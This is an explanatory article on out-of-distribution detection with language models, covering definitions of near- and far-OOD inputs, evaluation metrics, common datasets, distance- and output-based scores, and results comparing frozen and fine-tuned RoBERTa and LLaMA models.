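# Out-of-distribution detection with large language models: frozen models compared with fine-tuned ones across model sizes

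## What is an out-of-distribution input, and what does "zero-shot" mean here?

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that differ from those a machine-learning system's developers prepared it for. A system that recognises such an input can decline to answer, ask the user to rephrase, or hand the case to a person. With text, the system is usually a classifier, which sorts each message into one of a fixed list of categories. Unless the list includes "none of these", a message that fits no category still goes into the one that scores highest.

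Suppose a bank's developers train an assistant to handle money transfers, using requests such as "I would like to make a transfer." A customer asks it, "What is in my bank accounts?" This is an ordinary banking question in ordinary words, but the assistant has no category for it. Another customer asks, "Who was the first American in space?" Both questions are out-of-distribution (OOD). The balance question is near-OOD because it comes from the same domain as the transfer requests, and the trivia question is far-OOD because it comes from a different one. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023), a study of the LLaMA family of language models, uses all three sentences, though it pairs the trivia question with film reviews.

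Users often send such messages, since few know exactly what an assistant supports. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, called them "out-of-scope" queries, a term dialogue researchers still use. They also pointed out that the two possible errors have different consequences. A customer tries again if the assistant wrongly rejects a transfer request, but gets an irrelevant reply if it wrongly accepts a balance question. In their tests, the classifier BERT sorted about 96% of supported queries correctly, but no system caught more than 66% of the unsupported ones.

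### In-distribution relative to what?

In-distribution (ID) data are inputs of the kind found in the task's own dataset. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) formally defines the labelled examples as draws from a joint probability distribution over texts and labels, and a new text as ID if it comes from the text part of that distribution. A detector assigns each text x a score S(x) and accepts it as ID when S(x) is at least a threshold λ. Developers usually set λ so that the detector accepts a high share of ID texts, typically 95%.

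Before a language model is given a task, it has already learned from a very large collection of general text. Uppaal and colleagues state that "in-distribution" refers to the task's dataset, not to this general text, so an OOD input can still be familiar to the model. LLaMA's training text very probably mentions the first American in space many times, but the question about him is still OOD for a transfer assistant. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes OOD detection as identifying inputs that differ from the training distribution, which for a large language model could mean either the general text or the task's dataset.

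### Near, far and the kinds of shift

Far-OOD inputs come from a different domain or dataset. Near-OOD inputs come from the same domain but belong to classes the system does not cover, which Uppaal and colleagues call a same-domain shift. The boundary is a matter of convention. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), a paper on a software library for understanding text, uses four grades: "close" for missing classes within the same broad category, "mid" for classes from other broad categories of the same dataset, "far" for a different dataset and domain, and "very far" for computer-generated gibberish. Travel questions sent to a banking assistant would count as "mid" if both sets of queries came from one dataset, but they do not clearly fit either category in a two-way split.

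Out-of-distribution inputs can also be classified by what has changed in the text. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides a text's representation into semantic features, which vary with the label, and background features, which are independent of it. In a film review, the semantic features are words like "best" and "beautifully", which reveal whether the critic liked the film, and the background features include the word "movie".

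A background shift changes the second part. For example, book reviews use much the same words for praise and criticism as film reviews, but their subject is different. A semantic shift introduces classes the system has never had, as when someone asks a flight-booking assistant for meal vouchers. Real inputs often shift in both ways, and Arora and colleagues classify them by whichever change is larger.

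The distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD is separate from the distinction between semantic and background shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) counts both semantic and background shifts as possible sources of near-OOD data. Uppaal and colleagues classify most of their far-OOD tests, such as film reviews sent to a classifier of newsgroup posts, as semantic shift. Their one background-shift test pairs two collections of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2, which they treat as different domains because they are different datasets. Liu and colleagues exclude IMDB when SST-2 is the ID data because both are sentiment tasks.

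Whether a detector should flag a background shift is debatable. Arora and colleagues trained a classifier on film-review sentences and found it slightly more accurate on Yelp's business reviews (94.4%) than on film reviews (93.8%). A detector that flagged every Yelp review would have discarded correct answers, and they suggest that adapting the classifier to the new domain may be better in such cases. That option isn't available for a semantic shift, because the correct class is not among the classifier's labels.

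They also leave out inputs meant for a different task, because users generally know what a system is for. Much of the far-OOD evidence comes from tests that use such inputs. A common test gives a newsgroup classifier pairs of sentences written for a logic exercise, and a detector's success there is weak evidence of how it will handle the harder messages a deployed system receives.

Other papers use terms that overlap with these. Yang and colleagues use "covariate shift" for a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between input and label the same, which is close to background shift. They use "label shift" for a change in how common each label is, and "concept shift" for a change in what label a given input should get. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses "semantic shift" only for the appearance of new classes. *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution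 Detection* (Xu and Ding, 2024) uses "OOD detection" only for semantic shift and "anomaly detection" for covariate shift.

### The parts of a language model that matter here

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Liu and colleagues' example, "positive" becomes "posi" and "tive". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers that mix in information from the surrounding tokens. The vectors a layer outputs are called embeddings. A detector usually uses one embedding for the whole text, which it takes from a single token position, often in the second-to-last layer.

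An output layer at the end of the model converts an embedding into logits, one raw number for each possible answer. The possible answers are either the classes of a task or all the tokens the model could write next, depending on the output layer. The softmax function rescales the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

Research in this field repeatedly uses two model designs, encoders and decoders. In an encoder, such as RoBERTa, every token can draw on the whole text in both directions, and the model is trained to fill in hidden words. Uppaal and colleagues used the base version of RoBERTa, which has about 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model, also called weights), and took the embedding of a marker at the start of the text. In a decoder, such as LLaMA, each token can draw only on those before it, and the model is trained to predict the next token. Only the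 final position can reflect the entire text, so Liu and colleagues took the embedding of the last token. Their LLaMA models had 7 to 65 billion parameters. Even the smallest is more than fifty times the size of RoBERTa-base, so comparing the two studies mixes the effects of size and design.

Pre-training is the long first stage of training, which uses general text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on the task's ID data. In discriminative fine-tuning, developers replace the output layer with a new one that produces a logit for each class. In generative fine-tuning, they keep the original output layer and train the model to write the class name as text.

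Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less computing power than updating every weight. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA, up to a scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, which Liu and colleagues used, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. Liu and colleagues applied LoRA to four matrices in the attention part of each layer, where tokens exchange information.

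### Three settings under one name

In most of machine learning, "zero-shot" suggests that a model does a task without having seen any examples of it. The term is looser in OOD detection. Uppaal and colleagues use it for a setting in which the model is frozen, meaning that its parameters are not updated on any data, ID or OOD. The detector around the model still has plenty of information about the task, so a zero-shot result can require more in practice than the term suggests.

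In their own experiments, the detector uses the ID training set, which contains 11,314 posts for the newsgroup task. The frozen model computes an embedding for each post, and the detector compares a new text with those stored embeddings. One of their scores, the Mahalanobis distance, also needs the class labels, because it measures how far a text lies from the average embedding of each class. Their nearest-neighbour score needs only the stored embeddings. Liu and colleagues call their version of this setting "zero-grad", because no gradient (the signal that adjusts weights in training) is used to update the model, and they compute each score with the full ID validation set. "Zero-grad" is the more exact term, but Yang and colleagues call the same experiments "zero-shot" in their summary.

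A frozen model with only a few stored examples, say one to ten per class, also qualifies as zero-shot under Uppaal and colleagues' definition, although most people would call it few-shot. This setup suits a developer who has just added a category and has little data for it. Having so few examples affects some scores more than others. A single example per class is enough to measure a distance to, but not to estimate how widely the class spreads, which the Mahalanobis distance requires. Liu and colleagues report results with one, five and ten examples per class, but in a different setting, because they fine-tuned the model on those examples before testing it.

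The third setting is closest to the everyday sense of "zero-shot". The model is given a list of class names and asked in words whether a message fits any of them. It has no ID texts, only names such as "transfer" and what it learned about them in pre-training. Xu and Ding's definition of OOD detection with large language models starts from such a list, but in their 2024 survey they found that few researchers had yet tried direct prompting for OOD detection. A class name alone may also not show what the class covers. For example, the model can't tell from "transfer" whether the bank's assistant handles payments abroad, though it might be able to tell from a hundred stored requests.

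The distance scores that Uppaal's and Liu's groups applied to text all need ID examples to measure distance from. Xu and Ding describe a method for images, called Maximum Concept Matching, that uses class names instead. It relies on CLIP, a model trained to place pictures close to their captions in a shared embedding space. The method embeds the picture and the class names, and the score is the picture's highest similarity to any of the names.

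None of the three settings uses OOD examples, unlike supervised detection, in which developers collect unsuitable messages and train on them as an extra class. Larson and colleagues also tried supervised detection and found such messages expensive to gather, because only about 69% of the queries that crowd workers wrote in response to prompts for out-of-scope text were out of scope. A prompted model that returns a numerical score instead of a yes or no also needs a threshold, and the usual rule of accepting 95% of ID inputs requires a sample of ID inputs.

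### How researchers measure a detector

The most common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ID input scores as more in-distribution than a randomly chosen OOD input. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value of 1 means that every ID input scores higher than every OOD input.

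Suppose three ID messages score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD messages score 0.7 and 0.3. This gives six pairs of one ID and one OOD message. The ID messages at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than both OOD messages, which makes four correctly ordered pairs. The ID message at 0.6 scores higher than the OOD message at 0.3 but lower than the one at 0.7, which adds one more. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

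A bank has to pick a threshold, though. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With three ID messages, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold is 0.6. The detector then accepts the OOD message at 0.7 and rejects the one at 0.3, so FPR95 is 0.5, even though the same five scores gave a respectable AUROC.

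Liu and colleagues report this quantity as FAR@95. Arora and colleagues use nearly the same label, FAR95, for the reverse, the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. Figures from the two papers are therefore not comparable. On the toy scores, catching both OOD messages requires rejecting everything up to 0.7, which wrongly rejects one in three ID messages.

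AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on whether the detector is looking for ID or OOD inputs. When it is looking for ID inputs, precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID, and recall is the share of ID inputs that are accepted. AUPR summarises precision across all levels of recall. One standard way to compute it is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each ID input, which for the toy scores gives (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 3, or 0.92. Looking for OOD inputs instead, from the lowest score upward, gives (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83.

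AUPR also depends on how many inputs of each kind the test contains. One of Uppaal and colleagues' tests uses IMDB reviews as ID data and far fewer SST-2 sentences as OOD data. The same nearest-neighbour scores give an AUPR of 0.999 for finding ID inputs and 0.582 for finding OOD inputs, with an AUROC of 0.967. An AUPR figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which group is the target.

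### The recurring datasets

The UCI KDD Archive's *20 Newsgroups* (1999) contains 20,000 messages from Usenet, an early network of discussion forums, with 1,000 from each of 20 groups on subjects from hockey to cryptography. The messages include subject lines, signatures and quoted replies. According to *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a documentation page for the programming library scikit-learn, classifiers easily overfit to features such as the headers. If researchers leave these features in, a detector could tell a newsgroup post from a film review by its layout alone.

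SST-2 consists of text from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. It is the two-class version of a larger collection, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. It omits the neutral sentences, according to the dataset card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

*News Category Dataset* (Misra, 2022) describes NewsCategory, a set of about 210,000 headlines from the news site HuffPost, published between 2012 and 2022 and sorted into 42 categories. Uppaal and colleagues made it into a near-OOD test, with politics, crime and business among the ID categories and food, sports and travel among the OOD ones. They kept categories that are almost duplicates, such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture", on the same side of the split.

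Larson and colleagues' CLINC150 dataset has 22,500 short queries covering 150 intents (things a user might want done) in 10 domains, plus 1,200 out-of-scope queries in the same style, such as "how are my sports teams doing". It is used for both far-OOD and near-OOD tests. Uppaal and colleagues use its out-of-scope queries as far-OOD data, with newsgroup posts as the ID data. Liu and colleagues take a single domain, Banking or Travel, and treat half the intents as ID and the other half as OOD. Each domain has 15 intents, according to *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020), so these near-OOD tests involve only seven or eight known classes.

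Banking77 is a finer-grained collection of 13,083 customer-service queries with 77 intents, all from banking. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a harder complement to datasets that cover many domains. Some of its intents partly overlap, such as a top-up that failed and a top-up that the bank reversed. Researchers still test on both intent datasets, as in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026).

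## How is a language model turned into a detector?

A detector is a short calculation that developers add to a model after training. For each incoming message, the system takes four steps:

1. It runs the message through the model.
2. It reads off either an embedding from one of the last layers or the logits from the output layer.
3. It converts those numbers into a single score.
4. It compares the score with a threshold and accepts the message as in-distribution if the score is high enough.

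Most studies use one of five scores. Three are based on distance (Mahalanobis distance, cosine similarity and nearest-neighbour distance), and two are based on the model's output (maximum softmax probability and energy). A newer alternative compares the probabilities a model assigns to a text before and after fine-tuning. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) revisits this method.

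For distance-based scores, developers must choose where in the model to take the embedding. The choice seems to matter little in RoBERTa. With newsgroup posts as ID data and IMDB reviews as OOD data, Uppaal and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.988 from the frozen model using the marker at the start of the text, and 0.986 using the average over all tokens. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, took the embedding after an extra layer just before the class logits. When Uppaal and colleagues tried this on a fine-tuned model, with the sentence pairs of the RTE dataset as OOD data, the AUROC fell from 0.922 to 0.912.

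### Setting the threshold

To apply the usual 95% rule, developers score a sample of ID messages and place the threshold just above the lowest 5% of scores. In a sample of 1,000 messages, this rejects the 50 with the lowest scores.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the same procedure in terms of distances. The developer chooses α, the share of ID inputs they are willing to reject by mistake, and computes the distance from each of n reference points to its k-th nearest neighbour. They then sort these distances from smallest to largest and use the one at position n(1 − α) as the cut-off, which is the 950th distance for 1,000 points and α = 0.05.

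If developers set the threshold on the stored messages and count each message as its own nearest neighbour, then with k = 1 every distance is zero. The threshold is then zero too, and the detector will reject almost every new message. They can avoid this by leaving each message out of its own list of neighbours, or by setting the threshold on ID messages that they haven't stored.

A threshold set this way fixes only the rate at which supported requests are rejected, which will be about 5% as long as live traffic resembles the sample. For a bank that receives 10,000 supported requests a day, that is about 500 unnecessary rejections. The share of OOD messages that get through depends on how well the score separates them from ID messages, and measuring that requires OOD examples too.

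### Which direction is in-distribution?

In the formulas below, a higher score means that the input looks more in-distribution (ID). Published papers differ on this, and some contradict themselves. Zhou and colleagues state that higher scores mean an input is more likely to be out-of-distribution (OOD), but the minus sign in their Mahalanobis formula gives OOD inputs lower scores. Uppaal and colleagues accept a text when its score is above the threshold, but print the Mahalanobis distance without a minus sign. As printed, their detector would accept the most distant texts, although their near-perfect results show that they did not compute it that way. *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers* (2023) says that low scores indicate ID data, but then lists three formulas that all give ID data high scores.

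Anyone who copies a formula should therefore check its direction first. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of 0.95 into 0.05.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an embedding is by its distance from the average ID embedding, relative to the spread of the ID embeddings. The spread matters because ID embeddings usually vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. With the simpler straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the same value can be ordinary in one direction and very unusual in another.

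Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the version that most later work uses. Let h(x) be the embedding of a text x, and let μ_c be the average embedding of the ID examples in class c. The covariance matrix Σ records how far the ID examples spread around their own class averages in each direction. To compute it, one takes each example's difference from its class average, d, and averages the matrix d dᵀ over all examples. The score is

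S(x) = −min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

This is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. If an embedding were a single number, the expression inside the minimum would be the squared difference from the class average divided by the variance.

The score requires ID examples with class labels. All classes share one covariance matrix, which reduces the number of values to estimate. A RoBERTa-base embedding has 768 numbers, so its covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, and using a separate matrix for each of the 20 newsgroups would require estimating 20 times as many.

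Lee and colleagues also had a theoretical reason for sharing the matrix. If the embeddings of each class form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud and all the clouds have the same shape, the probability of each class given an embedding has exactly the form of a softmax classifier. They concluded that the embeddings of a trained softmax classifier might form such clouds. This argument gives less support for using the score on a frozen language model, which was not trained to separate the task's classes.

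The embeddings of each class may not follow a Gaussian distribution, even in a trained classifier. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on embeddings from an image classifier and found that no class did. A score that assumes Gaussian classes can still rank inputs well when the assumption is false, but then it has to be judged by its detection results.

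The matrix inverse Σ⁻¹ is another weak point, because it does not exist if the ID examples don't vary at all in some direction. According to *Igeood* (2022), a paper on OOD detection that uses this score as a baseline, this happens often, and researchers substitute a pseudo-inverse. The pseudo-inverse works normally in the directions where the data vary and leaves out the others. A new input that departs from the ID data in one of the omitted directions is surely suspicious, yet that departure adds nothing to its distance.

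To get their best results, Lee and colleagues also added a small, deliberately chosen disturbance to each input and combined the scores from many layers. The text studies discussed here leave out both steps. In one test, a classifier of ordinary photographs had to reject pictures of house numbers while accepting 95% of its own test images. Maximum softmax probability detected 32.5% of the house numbers, the plain Mahalanobis score detected 54.5%, and the full method detected 96.4%. Lee and colleagues set the layer weights for the full method using validation data that included OOD inputs, but found that they could also tune the method without any.

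### Cosine similarity and nearest neighbours

The other two distance-based scores compare a new text with individual stored examples, so they need no class labels and no covariance matrix. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In Zhou and colleagues' definition, which Liu and colleagues adopted for LLaMA, the score is the highest similarity to any example in the ID validation set:

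S(x) = max_i cos(h(x), h(x_i))

The detector compares a new message with individual stored examples rather than class averages, so one close match is enough for it to accept the message. This helps when a class covers several kinds of request, because the message only has to resemble one kind. It also makes the score vulnerable to mislabeled examples. If someone has filed a balance question among the stored transfer requests, the detector will accept other balance questions too.

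The k-nearest-neighbour score reduces this risk by looking further down the list. Sun and colleagues first rescale every embedding to length 1. They then sort the stored ID examples by their distance from the new input and use the distance to the k-th one:

S(x) = −‖z − z_(k)‖

Here z is the rescaled embedding of the input and z_(k) is that of its k-th nearest neighbour. With k = 10, one misfiled example alone can't get a message accepted.

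The rescaling was essential. In Sun and colleagues' image classifier, ID inputs had longer embeddings than OOD inputs, so two ID embeddings could be far apart even when they pointed in similar directions. Rescaling removed this effect and lowered FPR95 by about 61 percentage points.

Scaling the vectors to length 1 also makes the nearest-neighbour score closely related to the cosine score. The squared distance between two such vectors equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so the nearest stored example also has the highest cosine similarity. When k = 1 and the stored examples are the same, the two scores rank all inputs identically and have the same AUROC. Uppaal's nearest-neighbour results and Liu's cosine results are therefore more comparable than a reader might expect from the names.

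The best k depends on the data. Sun and colleagues used 50 for a dataset with 10 classes of images and 1,000 for ImageNet, which has more than a million images. Uppaal and colleagues found that k = 1 worked best for text in every setting they tried. With a model fine-tuned on newsgroup posts, detection stayed strong until k reached about 400 to 600, the number of posts in a class. Beyond that, even an ID post's k-th neighbour belongs to another class, so ID and OOD distances become similar. The frozen model did not have this problem, because its embeddings form one large cluster instead of one for each class.

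Sun and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the score. If the k-th neighbour is close, the ID data is dense around the input, so the distance can be used to estimate density. They prove that thresholding this distance gives the same decisions as the optimal (Bayes) classifier using estimated densities, provided that OOD inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense ID region. Near-OOD messages are unlikely to meet this condition, because the embeddings of questions about balances, for example, cluster near those of requests for transfers.

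The system has to store the embeddings, but they need little memory. The embeddings of Uppaal and colleagues' 11,314 newsgroup posts, at 768 numbers each, take up about 35 megabytes in standard precision. On ImageNet, nearest-neighbour detection took 10.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 7.0 for maximum softmax probability and 35.8 for Mahalanobis distance. Using a random 1% of the stored image embeddings worked almost as well as using all of them.

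### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers and the ID data form a single class. The class average is at (4, 0), and the one stored example is at the same point. The variance is 4 in the first direction and 0.25 in the second, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. Two new inputs have embeddings at (7, 0) and (4, 1.5).

| Input | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Cosine similarity |
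|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 0) | 3 | 2.25 | 1 |
| (4, 1.5) | 1.5 | 9 | 0.936 |

The input (7, 0) is more suspicious by Euclidean distance because it is twice as far from the average as the second input. The Mahalanobis distance reverses the order. The first input differs from the average by 3 in a direction where the variance is 4, so its squared distance is 9/4 = 2.25. The second differs by 1.5 in a direction where the variance is 0.25, so its squared distance is 2.25/0.25 = 9. The first is therefore 1.5 standard deviations from the average, and the second is 3.

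Cosine similarity also ranks (4, 1.5) as more suspicious than (7, 0), because it points about 20 degrees away from the stored example, while (7, 0) points in the same direction. The two scores agree only because the ID data happen to spread along the line from the origin through their average. They would disagree on an input at (40, 0), which still has a cosine similarity of 1 but has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 324. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it misses any input that is unusual only in its length.

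### Why one example per class is too few for Mahalanobis distance

With one example per class, each example is its own class average. Its difference from that average is zero, so the covariance matrix contains only zeros. This matrix has no inverse, and its pseudo-inverse is also all zeros, so every input gets the same distance and the detector can do no better than guess.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on one example per class. The Mahalanobis score then had an AUROC of 0.5 and an FPR95 of 1 on all four in-distribution datasets. With the same examples, the AUROC of cosine similarity ranged from 0.905 to 0.991.

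A few more examples improve the covariance estimate, but it still covers only a small share of the embedding's directions. With N examples in C classes, the covariance matrix can capture variation in at most N − C directions. Five examples for each of SST-2's two classes give at most eight directions, while LLaMA-7B's embeddings have 4,096. With five examples per class, the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.973 for cosine similarity. With ten per class, the Mahalanobis score rose to 0.967, although the model also had more data to learn from.

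The problem is less serious when only one class is new. All the classes share a covariance matrix, so the spread of a class with a single example can be estimated from the others. Lee and colleagues describe adding a class by computing its average and updating the shared matrix, without retraining the model. A bank with plenty of examples for its existing classes could therefore still use the Mahalanobis score after adding a class with only one example.

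### Maximum softmax probability

Output-based scores use the model's answer instead of its embedding. The simplest is the probability of the most likely class, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline. If f_i is the logit for class i, the score is

S(x) = max_i exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

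where Σ_j is a sum over all classes. It needs no stored texts, only a sample of ID messages to set the threshold. It does need an output layer that can classify the task. A frozen encoder such as RoBERTa has no such layer, and a newly added one starts with random weights, so Uppaal and colleagues used output-based scores only after fine-tuning.

The best-known problem with using a classifier's confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs is overconfidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. Training teaches a classifier to tell the known classes apart, so an input unlike any of them can still fall far from the boundary between two classes and receive a high probability.

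The score can still detect OOD inputs that receive high confidence, as long as ID inputs tend to receive higher confidence. The real digits received even higher probabilities than the noise, and the AUROC for separating the two was 0.90. The AUROC was lower, at 0.75, on a near-OOD text test in which Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small classifier on 15 of the 20 newsgroups and held out the other five.

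The score can also be too low for an ordinary ID message. If the message fits two overlapping classes, the model may split the probability between them. With only those two classes, the score could be as low as 0.5, and the detector might reject the message even though either class would have been a reasonable answer.

### Energy

The energy score keeps information that softmax discards. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, a different group from the one that tested LLaMA, define the energy of an input as the negative logarithm of the summed exponentials of its logits. ID inputs tend to have lower energy, so the detector uses the negative of that quantity:

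S(x) = log Σ_i exp(f_i)

The full definition also includes a temperature, which is 1 here. Like maximum softmax probability, the score requires a working output layer and ID messages to set the threshold, but no stored examples.

A two-class system might give one input logits of (2, 1) and another logits of (10, 9). Softmax depends only on the difference between logits, which is 1 in both cases, so both inputs get a maximum softmax probability of 0.731. Their energy scores are 2.31 and 10.31. If ID messages usually produce logits around 10, the first input is suspicious, but only the energy score separates it from the second. The energy score is also useful when an ID message fits both classes equally well. Logits of (10, 10) give a maximum softmax probability of just 0.5, but an energy score of 10.69, in line with other ID messages.

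Liu, Owens and colleagues found a similar pair among real images. An ID photograph and an OOD picture of a house number had nearly equal maximum softmax probabilities (1.0 and 0.99) but different energy scores (11.19 and 7.11).

The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest logit minus the energy score. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) derives this for classifiers of user requests and presents it as a proof that energy works better than maximum softmax probability, arguing that the largest logit and the energy score both tend to be higher for ID inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the useful signal. But the formula doesn't establish that the logits' overall level is a reliable signal. Standard training doesn't directly control that level, because adding the same constant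 to all of an input's logits raises the energy score by that constant but leaves the class probabilities, and therefore the training loss, unchanged.

The evidence that energy works better than maximum softmax probability is also mixed. For an image classifier tested on six OOD datasets, switching from maximum softmax probability to energy lowered the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six datasets. For text, Zhou and colleagues found almost no difference. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on each of four datasets, and the average FPR95 was 35.0% with maximum softmax probability and 34.7% with energy. It was much lower with two scores computed from the model's embeddings, at 7.3% with Mahalanobis distance and 9.7% with cosine similarity. Switching from an output-based score to an embedding-based one therefore mattered much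 more than switching between the two output-based scores.

### Adapting the scores to a decoder

Researchers developed these scores for classifiers, which have one output per class. A decoder such as LLaMA has one output for every possible next token, so Liu and colleagues had to decide which of its numbers to compute the scores from.

The distance-based scores used their original formulas, with the last token's embedding representing the whole sentence. Liu and colleagues attribute cosine similarity's strong results to LLaMA's embeddings being spread out in many directions.

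The output-based scores needed more adjustment because a class name can take several tokens, and its full probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Liu and colleagues simplified this by using only the first token of each name. For film reviews, the maximum softmax probability is the higher of the next-token probabilities of "posi" and "negative", and the energy score uses the same two tokens' logits.

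This shortcut fails if two class names begin with the same token. For example, "posi" would represent both "positive" and "position". In such cases, Liu and colleagues reworded one name, replacing "position" with "location", and saw no effect on classification. This is expected after fine-tuning, which teaches the model whichever names the developers choose. In a frozen model, the rewording changes which token's logit the detector uses, so the score may depend on the word chosen.

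The formula also does not specify whether the selected probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a frozen model gives "posi" a probability of 0.002 and "negative" 0.001, with the rest going to other tokens. The maximum is 0.002 without rescaling and 0.667 with it. The unscaled maximum mostly reflects how likely the model is to output a class name at all, while the rescaled maximum reflects only how likely the classes are relative to each other.

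In either case, the output-based scores assume that the model is about to name a class. A frozen LLaMA has not been trained on the task, and the template Liu and colleagues placed around each message only marks where the input ends and the output begins, without listing the classes. They give this as the reason output-based scores do poorly on frozen models. Generative and discriminative fine-tuning both solve this problem.

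## Does fine-tuning a small encoder help or hurt detection?

Until 2023, researchers usually built OOD detectors for text by fine-tuning a model on the ID data and computing the score from that model. Results in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) supported this practice, since a fine-tuned RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis score outperformed the other methods on every dataset. Uppaal and colleagues later found that a frozen model caught nearly all far-OOD inputs, and that fine-tuning made it worse at this but much better at detecting near-OOD inputs.

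The results below are for RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019, and may not carry over to models the size of LLaMA.

Uppaal and colleagues also describe themselves as the first to apply distance-based detection directly to a pre-trained language model, but Xu, Ren and colleagues had already done something close to this in *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021). They measured a text's Mahalanobis distance at each of the 12 layers of a frozen BERT or RoBERTa, then gave the 12 distances to a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around a single set of examples. Uppaal and colleagues added a systematic comparison with models fine-tuned on class labels.

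### The comparison

Uppaal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa for ten epochs (passes through the training data) with three objectives. One is cross-entropy, the standard objective, which penalises the model by −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct class. Another is task-adaptive pre-training, which first repeats RoBERTa's original training exercise, filling in hidden words, for three epochs on the task's own texts, and then continues with cross-entropy.

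Supervised contrastive training adds a penalty on the embeddings to the cross-entropy penalty. For a text i and another text p of the same class, the added penalty is

−log [ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_a exp(z_i · z_a / τ) ]

averaged over all such pairs. Here z is an embedding rescaled to length 1, the sum runs over the other texts in the batch, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly the closest texts count. The penalty is small only when a text lies closer to its own class than to the others.

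The table gives FPR95 (in per cent, lower is better) with the Mahalanobis score. MNLI and RTE contain sentence pairs for testing logical inference, and Multi30K contains image captions.

| ID data | OOD data | Frozen | Cross-entropy | Task-adaptive | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 | 0.0 | 8.7 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| 20 Newsgroups | MNLI | 0.0 | 16.6 | 17.5 | 15.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 0.0 | 28.5 | 35.2 | 24.8 |
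| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 1.2 | 20.6 | 15.9 | 15.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Multi30K | 0.0 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 20.1 |
| 20 Newsgroups | NewsCategory | 0.0 | 23.4 | 24.3 | 21.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups | CLINC150 | 0.0 | 18.9 | 21.3 | 23.0 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.4 | 61.8 | 68.3 | 80.0 |
| NewsCategory (some classes) | NewsCategory (other classes) | 93.9 | 47.9 | 50.2 | 46.7 |

On the seven newsgroup tests, the frozen model accepted 1.2% of the IMDB reviews as in-distribution and almost none of the other OOD data. Even the best of the three fine-tuned models accepted about a quarter of the RTE sentence pairs.

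Fine-tuning hurt detection most on the background-shift test, where both datasets contain film reviews. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy raised FPR95 from 0.4% to 61.8%. The choice of score mattered here too, because the frozen model's FPR95 was 21.0% instead of 0.4% with the nearest-neighbour score.

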